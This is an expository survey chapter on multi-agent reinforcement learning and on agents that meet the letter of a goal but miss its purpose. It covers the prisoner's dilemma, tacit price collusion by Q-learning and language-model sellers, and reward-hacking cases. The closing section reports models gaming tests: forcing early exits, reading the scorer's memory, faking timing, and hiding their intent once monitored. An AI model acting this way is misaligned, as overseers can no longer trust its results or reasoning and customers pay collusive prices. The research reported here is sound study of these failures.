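In 2001 Littman recast what Nash-Q could guarantee as a simpler method, *friend-or-foe Q*. Somebody tells the agent in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe. Against a foe, the agent uses the minimax value. With a friend, it uses the highest value in its own table, assuming the friend will do its part. Neither rule requires computing an equilibrium, so the learner avoids Nash-Q's ambiguity. However, neither label fits the other player when a robot is trying both to avoid a jam and to go first.

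*Correlated-Q*, which Amy Greenwald and colleagues proposed in 2002, instead uses *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. A traffic light at the doorway could show A green (dare) and B red (yield) half the time, and the reverse otherwise. A robot that sees red would get 0 instead of 1 by daring, and a robot that sees green would get 2 instead of 3 by yielding. If both follow the light, each averages 2, compared with 1.5 if they randomise separately.

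The methods value the same doorway very differently.

| Method | Value of the doorway to A | Assumption about B |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q | 3 | B yields so that A can dare |
| Foe-Q | 1 | B does whatever is worst for A |
| Nash-Q | 3, 1 or 1.5 | B plays its part in the equilibrium A has picked |
| Correlated-Q, favouring the worse-off agent | 2 | B obeys the same signal |

Games usually have many correlated equilibria, so the agents still need a rule for choosing one. Greenwald and colleagues suggested several, including maximizing the total payoff and maximizing the payoff of the worse-off agent. Their simulations converged, but they had no proof of convergence. Shoham, Powers and Grenager thought the method openly acknowledged that agents need a coordinating device, such as a traffic light. They accepted that need but objected that a program can calculate what such a device would achieve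 even when the agents don't have one. They also noted that the simulated agents seemed to end up in ordinary Nash equilibria, which don't require a shared signal.

### Win or learn fast

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso began by asking what a learner should achieve. In 2001 they set two requirements: the learner should always settle on a fixed policy, and if the other agents settle on fixed policies, its policy should be a best reply to theirs. When every agent meets both requirements, their policies must form a Nash equilibrium. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006), Shoham, Powers and Grenager said they believed this was the first formal standard for such learners in artificial intelligence.

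Under the *win or learn fast* rule, an agent changes its policy slowly when it is doing better than expected and quickly when it is doing worse. In matching pennies, for example, the matcher wins if both coins show the same face, and each player continually shifts its chance of showing heads in whichever direction improves its expected result. Suppose the steps are very small, and the matcher starts with a 0.5 chance of heads and its opponent with 0.9. If both players learn at the same constant rate, they circle the equilibrium without reaching it. If each learns four times as fast when it is losing, they spiral in toward it.

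| Stage of the cycle | Whose chance of heads | Equal rates | Four times as fast when losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Opponent | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Quarter turn | Matcher | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Half turn | Opponent | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Three-quarter turn | Matcher | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Full turn | Opponent | 0.90 | 0.525 |

At every point in the cycle, the winner is moving away from a probability of one half and the loser is moving back towards it. Slowing the winner and speeding up the loser therefore halves the distance from equilibrium at each quarter turn.

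Bowling and Veloso proved convergence only for two players with two actions each, and for an idealised learner that knows enough about the equilibrium to tell whether it is winning. The practical version judges this by comparing the agent's current policy with its average past policy. Shoham and colleagues thought the two requirements were too weak in one respect, because many opponents never settle on a fixed policy, and too strong in another, because an exact best reply may be impossible to find if the opponent can use any strategy. An algorithm can also meet both requirements while converging to a poor equilibrium.

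### The prisoner's dilemma without memory

The prisoner's dilemma is difficult because its equilibrium, mutual defection, leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would. In the version most experiments use, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Consider a learner that keeps one value for each action and remembers nothing about earlier rounds. If its partner cooperates with probability q, the average payoffs are

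- 3q for cooperating,
- 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q for defecting.

If the partner cooperates with probability q, defecting earns an average of 1 + q more per round than cooperating. This advantage is always at least 1, and it is largest when the partner always cooperates, because there is more to exploit. Two learners that accurately estimate the average payoff of each action will both defect and earn 1 each per round.

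All the algorithms described so far lead to mutual defection if the agents treat every round as the same state, so all of them succeed by the standard of convergence. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round and the only correlated equilibrium. Friend-Q chooses defection because it offers the highest possible payoff, 5, and foe-Q chooses it because it guarantees at least 1. Win or learn fast only affects how quickly the agents reach mutual defection.

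### Punishment and patience

An agent that remembers can make its partner's future depend on the present. Suppose that B cooperates until A first defects, and defects for ever afterwards. With discount rate γ, A's choices are worth

- 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ) if it always cooperates,
- 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ) if it defects from now on.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, or γ ≥ 0.5. Two agents that both follow B's policy are then in equilibrium, and each earns 3 per round. Always defecting is also still an equilibrium, so repetition makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

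A milder policy, *tit for tat*, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. An agent facing it has a third option, which is to defect and cooperate in turn, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This is worth 5/(1 − γ²). Comparing the three totals gives the best reply:

| Discount rate | Best reply to tit for tat |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Always defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Alternate between defecting and cooperating |
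| Above 2/3 | Always cooperate |

Tit for tat needs a more patient partner than permanent punishment does, because it forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. But permanent punishment is dangerous among learners, which have to explore, because a single exploratory defection ends cooperation for good. If each of two agents tries defecting once in a hundred rounds on average, the chance that neither has done so after a hundred rounds is about 13 per cent.

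### Sandholm and Crites's experiments

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested what Q-learners would learn to do in that game. Earlier experiments had mostly used teams or zero-sum games. Sandholm and Crites varied how many past rounds the agents could see, how long they explored, and whether they stored their values in a table or in a recurrent neural network, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round.

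Every learner found the best reply to tit for tat. Playing against tit for tat is an ordinary Markov decision process, because its rule never changes and its next move depends only on the learner's last one. Two Q-learners playing each other had much more trouble. Each changed the other's environment as it learned, and neither began with a policy that encourages cooperation, as tit for tat does.

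The agents that did best saw longer histories, used tables rather than networks, and explored for longer. Longer histories require many more states. One past round has four possible outcomes, so an agent that sees one round needs four states, and an agent that sees three rounds needs 64. Perhaps surprisingly, tables beat the networks, which had potentially unlimited memory. This may be because a table keeps its entries separate, so learning about one history doesn't change what the agent has learned about another, but the experiments did not establish that this was the reason.

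### Cooperation by accident

Q-learners can also come to cooperate without punishment. The argument that a learner without memory must defect assumes that it accurately estimates the average reward for both actions, but a real learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken.

Suppose two agents without memory have been cooperating for a long time. Each values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1.75, an estimate left over from earlier mutual defection. They consider only immediate payoffs and have a learning rate of 0.5. Then one of them, A, tries defecting once.

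| Round | Moves | A's values after the round (cooperate, defect) | B's values after the round (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A defects, B cooperates | 3, 3.38 | 1.5, 1.75 |
| 2 | Both defect | 3, 2.19 | 1.5, 1.38 |
| 3 | Both cooperate | 3, 2.19 | 2.25, 1.38 |

B defected in round 2 because the loss had lowered the value it assigned to cooperating. One round of mutual defection then lowered the value both agents assigned to defecting, enough that they returned to cooperation. An observer would see a betrayal, retaliation and a return to cooperation, although neither agent can remember the betrayal or plan ahead.

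If A experiments again after cooperation has fully recovered, the pair follow the same rule through seven uneven rounds and end up both defecting. An early analysis cited in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a 2026 article, similarly found that independent Q-learners could settle on cooperation but were prone to cascades of defection when competition was strong.

### Pricing agents

Designers usually want their agents to cooperate, but customers do not want two shops to cooperate in keeping prices high. In the shops' prisoner's dilemma, keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is defection.

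Gerald Tesauro, who had built TD-Gammon, and Jeffrey Kephart studied competing sellers at IBM. Their paper *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2002) describes two sellers setting prices in three simulated markets. Sellers that considered only their immediate profit fell into price wars, undercutting each other until one raised its price and the cycle restarted. Q-learning sellers, which took future profits into account, made more money, and the price wars became milder or stopped. Two sellers learning at the same time were not guaranteed to converge, but they did in all three markets when the discount rate was low, and in some cases when it was high. The paper presented the higher profits and milder price wars as a success for the sellers' agents, though economists later treated the tendency of such agents to avoid price wars as a problem for competition law.

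The best-known experiment is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). Two Q-learning sellers chose among 15 prices, and each could see both prices from the previous round, which gives 225 states. The discount rate was 0.95. The sellers could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. On a scale where 0 per cent is the profit of competing sellers and 100 per cent is the profit of a monopoly, they averaged between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning and exploration rates.

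High prices alone could have come from sellers that had not learned to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to roughly the old level over the next several rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable, and the pattern resembled a cartel's temporary punishment. This is stronger evidence than the sequence in the table above because these agents could base their prices on what had just happened. The effect weakened as sellers were added, to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

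Critics have questioned how far this applies outside the simulation. In one typical setting, the sellers took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. A firm could train its agent in advance, but only against a simulated rival, and the real rival may behave differently.

Other critics dispute the cause. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that learners reached high prices when they updated their estimates only for the price they charged, but priced close to the competitive level when they also worked out what other prices would have earned. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin likewise argued that apparent collusion can result from too little exploration. Both criticisms fit the accidental cooperation between agents without memory, which would end if each agent knew that defecting was worth 5. They do not fully explain the retaliation that Calvano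 and colleagues observed. The distinction matters to regulators because better exploration would fix a failure to learn but might make punishment more reliable among agents that retaliate.

Pricing agents built on language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave two such agents a pricing task and a record of recent prices and profits. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high prices went, and the agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. The models' parameters were fixed throughout, so the agents were not running a faster version of Q-learning. They started with general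 knowledge of pricing, which Sandholm and Crites's learners had lacked.

### What was the question?

By 2003 Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager thought that the work on general-sum games had a more basic flaw than any in its proofs. Researchers proposed a learning rule, showed that it converged to a Nash equilibrium when every agent used it, and counted this as success without saying what problem the rule was meant to solve. In their critical survey, the three asked what question Nash-Q was supposed to answer. A revised version of the survey became the lead article in a 2007 debate in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

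Part of the objection is to equilibrium itself. An agent can use a minimax policy to decide what to do, but it can't use a Nash equilibrium that way unless it is already in one. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a rock, paper, scissors tournament that drew 495 people to Toronto in 2005. The equilibrium policy is to play each action a third of the time, but the winner said he tried to read his opponents' minds.

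They also argue that an agent in company cannot separate learning from teaching. In the following game, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down pays the row player one more than Up whatever the column player does, so an ordinary learner plays Down. The column player then learns to play Left, and the row player gets 2. The row player does better by persisting with Up, because the column player then learns to play Right and the row player gets 3.

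The same objection applies to a popular standard called *no regret*. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating one fixed action, given the moves the other agents actually made. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent has earned 30. Defecting every time against the same ten moves would have earned 50, so its regret is 20, and a no-regret learner moves towards defection. The calculation holds the partner's moves fixed, although the partner would have stopped cooperating. Shoham and colleagues point out that the standard therefore rules out cooperation through tit for tat.

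As a remedy, they proposed that researchers state which of several aims their work served. The 2003 survey listed four aims, and the later article added a fifth, computational aim.

| Aim | Question | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Can a learning process find an equilibrium, or some other property of a game? | It finds the property with reasonable effort |
| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn alongside other learners? | The model matches their behaviour |
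| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? | No agent would gain by switching to another rule |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should a designer make the parts of one system adapt to one another? | The system performs well at an acceptable cost |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent act to earn a high reward among agents of a given kind? | It earns a high reward |

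The 2003 survey recommended the last of these for artificial intelligence and found no heading that fit Nash-Q. Shoham and Powers later proposed a standard for the one it recommended. A learner should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, guarantee itself close to its minimax payoff against any other opponent, and do well against copies of itself. Their first algorithm met this standard for opponents with fixed policies, and later ones met it for opponents that respond to recent history.

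### Two replies

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, welcomed the list but thought game theory was too narrow a framework for the subject. Researchers can describe robot soccer as a game on paper, but this doesn't help them build a good player, because nobody could compute an equilibrium for 22 players with incomplete information. In his own work, Stone had asked which parts of the task an agent could learn. He also questioned whether auctions were game theory's great practical success, since the simplifications behind some designs had left loopholes that bidders exploited.

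He objected more narrowly to the point about teaching. An agent can learn without assuming anything about the others, but it can only teach an agent that learns. In the game of chicken, an agent that always dares will train a learner to yield, but if two such agents meet, both get nothing.

*What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (Tuyls and Parsons, 2007) accepts the five aims but argues that they are not separate, comparing the field to a stew whose ingredients have flavoured one another. In Tuyls and Parsons's view, an agent in a real system cooperates with some agents and competes with others, and changes partners over time, so the two prescriptive aims merge. They recall Rosenschein and Zlotkin's example of parents who share the school run. Each parent only wants to save time, but the arrangement as a whole looks like a form of distributed control.

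They also used *replicator dynamics* to defend equilibria. In this population model, a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, and the model's equations are formally linked to Q-learning. If the population returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance, that equilibrium is a prediction of where learners will end up. One study they describe used the model to compare two kinds of auction, each starting with half the traders using an automated bidding strategy and half using one that imitates people. The automated strategy took over in one kind of auction, and the strategy that imitates people took over in the other.

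In the prisoner's dilemma, the population always moves to defection if the only strategies are cooperating and defecting, but the prediction can change if the researcher includes other strategies. Suppose agents meet for ten rounds at a time and choose between tit for tat and constant defection. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player earns 9. If x is the share of tit-for-tat players, their average payoff is 9 + 21x and the defectors' is 10 + 4x. Tit for tat therefore spreads whenever x is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent, while a population that starts below that share ends in defection.

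Neither reply disputed the charge that researchers had been vague about their aims, and Tuyls and Parsons thought that work with mixed aims needed the most clarity. The prisoner's dilemma supports the charge, because algorithms that reliably converged to a payoff of 1 met their designers' standard even though agents that could reward and punish could have earned 3. In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2011) found that most of the leading algorithms still performed poorly in some important repeated games because they could not make profitable compromises.

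## When agents meet the letter of a goal and miss its purpose

A single agent, like the algorithms that converged to mutual defection, can do well on the goal or reward its designer stated and still defeat the purpose behind it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *reward hacking*. Agents that don't learn can have the same problem, and one early and detailed treatment of it concerned a planning program that had no reward function.

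### An agent that frees disk space

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to stop agents from doing harm while they carry out orders. They worked on *softbots*, software robots that run errands on a computer. In one of their scenarios, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds, but the user finds that it has deleted irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

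"The First Law of Robotics" by Weld and Etzioni takes its title from a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov, in which a robot must not injure people and must obey orders unless doing so would break that rule. Asimov did not define harm precisely, and a planner needs a precise definition. Weld and Etzioni considered using a utility function, which ranks states of the world by how good they are. They decided against it because the planner would have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. Making the agent prove that each action is harmless before taking it would also require too much computing. Carefully engineered reactive agents like Brooks's might be safe, but someone would have to repeat the engineering for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

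They settled on two kinds of constraint that an ordinary planner could handle. The stricter one, *dont-disturb*, names a condition that the agent must never make false. To protect the user's documents, one could write

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) or is-a-file(f))

where f stands for any file. The agent may delete a file that has a backup, but not the only copy of anything. This constraint overrides orders. If the softbot can free the space only by deleting the sole copy of a paper, it must refuse.

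The definition compares each later state of the world with the state in which the agent received its order. Write W₀ for that initial state and Wⱼ for the state after the agent's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every particular case of C,

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

A dont-disturb constraint does not require an agent to repair what was already wrong. Suppose the constraint says that nobody else can read Gore's files, but one of them is already readable when the agent starts. The agent may leave that file as it is, as long as it does not expose any others. Limiting the constraints in this way also keeps them from contradicting one another, because an agent can always satisfy all of them by doing nothing. Ordinary requirements may be impossible to meet together, and no procedure can detect this in every case.

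### Four responses to a forbidden effect

The planner checks each action before adding it to a plan. Suppose it is considering the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes that file. The planner works out that the deletion would break the constraint whenever paper.tex is not on tape. It then has four possible responses.

| Response | When the planner can use it | For "rm paper.tex" |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The action's effect was already true at the start | Unavailable, because the file existed at the start |
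| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can prevent | Unavailable, because the command deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | The planner can make the constraint hold in another way | Copy the paper to tape, then delete it |
| Refuse | Always | Leave the paper alone and look for another way to free space |

The two unavailable responses work in other cases. The planner can disavow the deletion of a temporary file it created, because the file did not exist at the start. It can confront a clean-up program that deletes old drafts only when a "purge" setting is on, by adding a subgoal to switch the setting off before running the program.

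Checking one action against one constraint takes little time, but the effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Each rejected action leaves fewer plans to consider, which can speed up the search. However, the planner may have to search much deeper to find a safe plan, and it may never stop.

### Cleaning up afterwards

The weaker constraint, *restore*, lets the agent violate a condition while it works, provided it restores the condition by the end. A softbot that searches old mail for a message may have to uncompress the files, and restore(compressed(f)) requires it to compress them again. If the agent can obey the user only by leaving a file uncompressed, it does so, because Weld and Etzioni thought a direct order should take precedence over tidiness, though not over safety.

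The planner first finds a safe way to achieve the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then adds clean-up goals and drops any it cannot achieve. It has to check the clean-up actions too, because wiping a countertop can put crumbs on a clean floor.

This procedure can leave a mess even when a tidy plan exists. If two actions would achieve the goal, the planner may choose the one that does permanent damage because it has not yet checked for tidiness. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they investigated. They thought this was because most actions in kitchens and on computers are easy to reverse.

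### What the softbot would have to know

Both constraints rest on the usual assumptions of planning programs at the time: the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state, nobody else changes anything, and every action has exactly the effects in its description. In the disk example, the paper can be lost when these assumptions fail. If the tape drive has failed without reporting an error, the agent deletes the only copy after "archiving" it. The paper is also lost if a colleague later erases the tape. The definition does not protect a paper that the user saves after giving the order, because it was not there at the start.

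Weld and Etzioni listed further kinds of harm that their constraints did not cover. Some resources, such as the eggs in an omelette, cannot be restored once used. An agent should use as little of them as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least may mean examining every plan. Asimov's law also forbade harm through inaction. Extending the constraints to other people's actions would make the agent try to prevent users from harming themselves. But it would not know what users were trying to do or when they had finished, so it might tidy away something they were still using. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

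Somebody has to write the constraints, and a constraint can itself miss its purpose, a problem that better sensors would not solve. The backup constraint requires that each file still exist. An agent with a command for emptying files could free most of the disk by cutting every document to zero length, because the empty files would still exist. Like the social laws that kept warehouse robots apart, the constraints work only as far as the designer has foreseen what the agents might do.

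### A bicycle that rode in circles

A reinforcement learner can discover behaviour its designer never considered, whereas a planner can use only the actions on its list. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. They used a form of Sarsa, the learning rule that the keepaway players later used.

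The balancing part went well. Randløv (1998) explains in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article for physicists, that the agent received the bicycle's tilt, how the tilt was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. An agent needed about 500 falls on average to learn to balance, and the experimenters stopped training once it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

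Riding to a distant goal was harder, because an agent rewarded only on arrival may almost never arrive by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used *shaping*, an idea from behavioural psychology in which the trainer also rewards steps in the right direction. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent earned rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

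The learning algorithm worked as intended. It found a good policy for the reward it received, so more training would only have made the agent better at riding in circles.

### Paying for progress without paying for laps

If an agent earns 1 point for each step toward the goal and loses nothing for a step away, it can keep earning 1 point every two steps by going back and forth. Deducting 1 point for each step away cancels this gain.

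Klassen gives a slightly larger example in slides about a later paper on shaping. A road has four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of -1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. To help the agent learn the way faster, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions. The table shows the undiscounted total reward for an agent that starts at the first position. A detour is one step back followed by one step forward.

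| Route to the goal | No bonus | 3 for each forward move | 3 for each forward move, −3 for each backward move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| With one detour | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| With ten detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

If the agent gains points for moving forward but loses none for moving backward, each detour adds 1 point, so the agent does best by never arriving. If each backward move loses what a forward move gains, every route earns exactly 9 points more than it would without a bonus, so the straight route stays best.

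Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. Any policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and the reverse holds too.

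The reason becomes clear when one adds up the bonuses over a whole run. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

When the shaping rewards are added up, the potential of every later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the agent's actions can't affect that. Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards for teams work for a similar reason, since they also change an agent's reward only by an amount the agent can't affect.

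The discount rate in the formula ensures that a step forward and back yields no net reward. With γ at 0.9 and potentials of 0 and 1, the step forward adds 0.9 and the step back subtracts 1. The step back comes one step later, so its penalty is discounted to 0.9 and the two cancel. A flat bonus of 1 forward and −1 back would leave a net gain of 0.1, because the penalty is discounted and the earlier reward is not. The flat rewards cancel only for an agent that does not discount.

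Ng and colleagues also showed that any bonus not derived from a potential can make a worse policy look best in some environment, although multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless. Other bonuses may be safe if the designer knows more about the environment. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, the finding that potential-based bonuses are safe was a rediscovery, since Porteus had published a version of it in 1975.

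The theorem leaves the choice of potential to the designer. The ideal potential is each state's true long-run value, which would make learning easy, but a designer who knew those values would not need a learner. A rough estimate can still help. Ng and colleagues tested this on a square grid where a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They set each square's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away had a potential of −10. Agents with this bonus learned faster than agents without it, and a potential half as large also helped. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected.

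### When the original reward is at fault

A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged even when the original reward misstates the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, from 2016, describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course.

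The boat's circling resembles the bicycle's, but it had a different cause. Randløv and Alstrøm added a faulty bonus to a sound goal, and they could have corrected it by basing the bonus on a potential function. In the boat race the score was the reward, so adding any potential-based bonus would at most have helped the agent find the lagoon sooner. OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have prevented the circling. It also suggested training on many similar games to infer a "common sense" reward, which would probably favour finishing the race. That reward could still be wrong if the other games had the same gaps in their scoring.

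### Working back from behaviour to reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) had already taken up the idea of inferring a reward in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They reversed the usual problem by starting with the behaviour of somebody who does a task well and looking for the reward function that this behaviour maximises. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates this with driving. Recording a good driver is easier than writing a reward by hand, because a designer would have to list everything a good driver does, from stopping at red lights to keeping off the pavement, and decide how much each item counts.

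The designer could instead have the agent copy the driver's actions, but then the agent would have nothing to copy in situations the driver never faced. With a reward function, the agent can still work out which actions would maximise the reward in those situations.

Ng and Russell started by describing all the reward functions that would make the observed policy the best one. In every state, the chosen action must have a long-run value at least as high as any other action. The trouble is that far too many reward functions pass this test. Suppose a person walks along a corridor to a door at the right-hand end and stays there. All of the following fit:

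- 1 point for each moment at the door, and 0 elsewhere.
- 100 points for each moment at the door, and 0 elsewhere.
- A loss of 1 point for each moment away from the door.
- Any of these, with a potential-based bonus added.
- 0 points everywhere, whatever the person does.

An all-zero reward fits the observed policy because it makes every policy equally good, so the observed one is among the best. Ge makes the same point in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides on a later method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng.

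Ng and Russell chose the candidate reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the all-zero reward, whose margin is zero, and linear programming can find the answer efficiently. Two of their three algorithms require the complete policy. One of these is for small problems with a table of states, and the other is for problems with a large or infinite number of states, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. The third algorithm needs only a set of recorded journeys, which is closer to what somebody watching a driver would have. All three worked on simple test problems. However, choosing the widest margin is a convenient way to break ties and gives little evidence of what the person wanted.

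The shaping theorem shows that adding a potential-based bonus to a reward does not change which behaviour is best. For the same reason, a designer who tries to infer the reward from that behaviour cannot tell whether it includes such a bonus, however much of the behaviour they observe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) builds on the theorem to describe the full set of reward changes that leave the best policies the same.

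This often does no harm if the agent will work in the same environment as the person, but it matters when the environment changes. The person in the corridor may have been walking to the door or to a window beside it. If builders move the door to the left-hand end, an agent rewarded for reaching the door will go left, while one rewarded for reaching the window will go right.

Seeing the person act in both corridors would settle the question. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that observers can recover the reward of someone who chooses better actions more often, but not always, if they see that person act under two different discount rates or in environments that differ enough. Such imperfect choices reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. In the example used earlier for Claus and Boutilier's learners, an agent with a temperature of 16 picks an action worth 7 over one worth 3 in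 56 per cent of cases. An observer who sees only these choices and knows the temperature can calculate the gap of 4, but cannot tell whether the actions are worth 7 and 3 or 107 and 103.

The method Ge describes also assumes that the expert performs the task optimally. If a driver habitually brakes late, the algorithm has to find a reward for which late braking is right. A better model of human error would help, but somebody would have to know which parts of the behaviour are errors, and that is close to knowing the reward already. Even so, Abbeel and Ng's method helped in practice to control a four-legged walking robot, a car in a highway simulator and an autonomous helicopter.

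### Checking again after learning

If an agent keeps learning in use, its designer has another problem even after stating the goal correctly and testing the agent, because the tests covered an earlier version of it. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) wanted agents that could adapt, remain predictable and respond in time, three requirements that seem to conflict.

Her agents follow plans written as *finite-state automata*, which are lists of states with rules for moving between them. An agent adapts by evolutionary learning, which makes small changes to its plan. Before the agent starts work, a verification program checks that the plan satisfies certain constraints in all circumstances. The program repeats this check after every change, and if a constraint no longer holds, the agent repairs its plan.

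A complete check can be slow, and the agent may need to act before it finishes. Gordon proved that some kinds of change can never break some kinds of constraint, so the agent can make those changes without a new check. For other changes, she developed *incremental* methods, which reuse the earlier verification instead of starting again.

Some changes to an agent's plan are safe because they cannot break a given constraint. Suppose a planetary rover must never transmit while another rover is transmitting, and must eventually deliver every sample it collects. If learning removes a rule from the rover's plan, this cannot open a new path to a forbidden transmission, so the first constraint still holds. But it may have removed the only path back to base, so the program has to check the second constraint again. Adding a rule could break either constraint, because the new rule might lead to a forbidden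 transmission or to a loop in which the rover never delivers anything.

Gordon tested the approach on rovers whose plans evolved together and on a board game in which one agent evolved its strategy. The questions she left open included whether incremental checking still saves time when an agent makes several changes at once, as many learning methods do. She also left the repair of faulty plans largely to future work.

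Hers was the only remedy from this period to deal directly with an agent that keeps changing. However, it requires a plan simple enough for a program to check exhaustively, and TD-Gammon's neural network was already too complex for that. It also requires someone to specify the right constraints. A verifier could show that a softbot's plan never breaks the rule about backups, but the softbot could still empty every file if no rule prohibited it.

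### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

The agents controlling the bicycle and the boat learned about their tasks only through the reward. A *language-model agent*, which makes decisions using a large language model connected to tools, has also learned a great deal from text about what people want from software, races and exams. Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, often on programming tasks where the reward depends on passing automatic tests, which are a proxy for working software much as the targets were a proxy for winning the race.

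*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at OpenAI that learned during reinforcement learning to make programs exit before all the tests had run, which the training system counted as a pass. A second model that read the first one's written reasoning caught much of this, because the reasoning often stated the plan openly. The researchers then penalised the first model for such reasoning. Under strong pressure, it stopped writing down its intention to cheat but continued to cheat, which met the letter of the new goal but not its purpose.

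In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported similar behaviour in finished models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one task OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that, and interfered with the timing so that its program seemed fast. METR found cheating in about 30 per cent of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks and in under 1 per cent at a larger set of software tasks. One possible reason is that the agent could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR described such a case to o3 and asked ten times whether it fitted the user's intentions, o3 answered no every time.

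The early remedies, constraints and inverse reinforcement learning, both supply information about the purpose that the stated goal leaves out. The boat-racing agent lacked that information, but o3 could give it when asked and cheated anyway. This doesn't show that o3 considered the user's wishes while it worked, since its later answers may have little to do with what shaped its actions. Still, if training has rewarded passing the test, more information about the purpose will probably not be enough.

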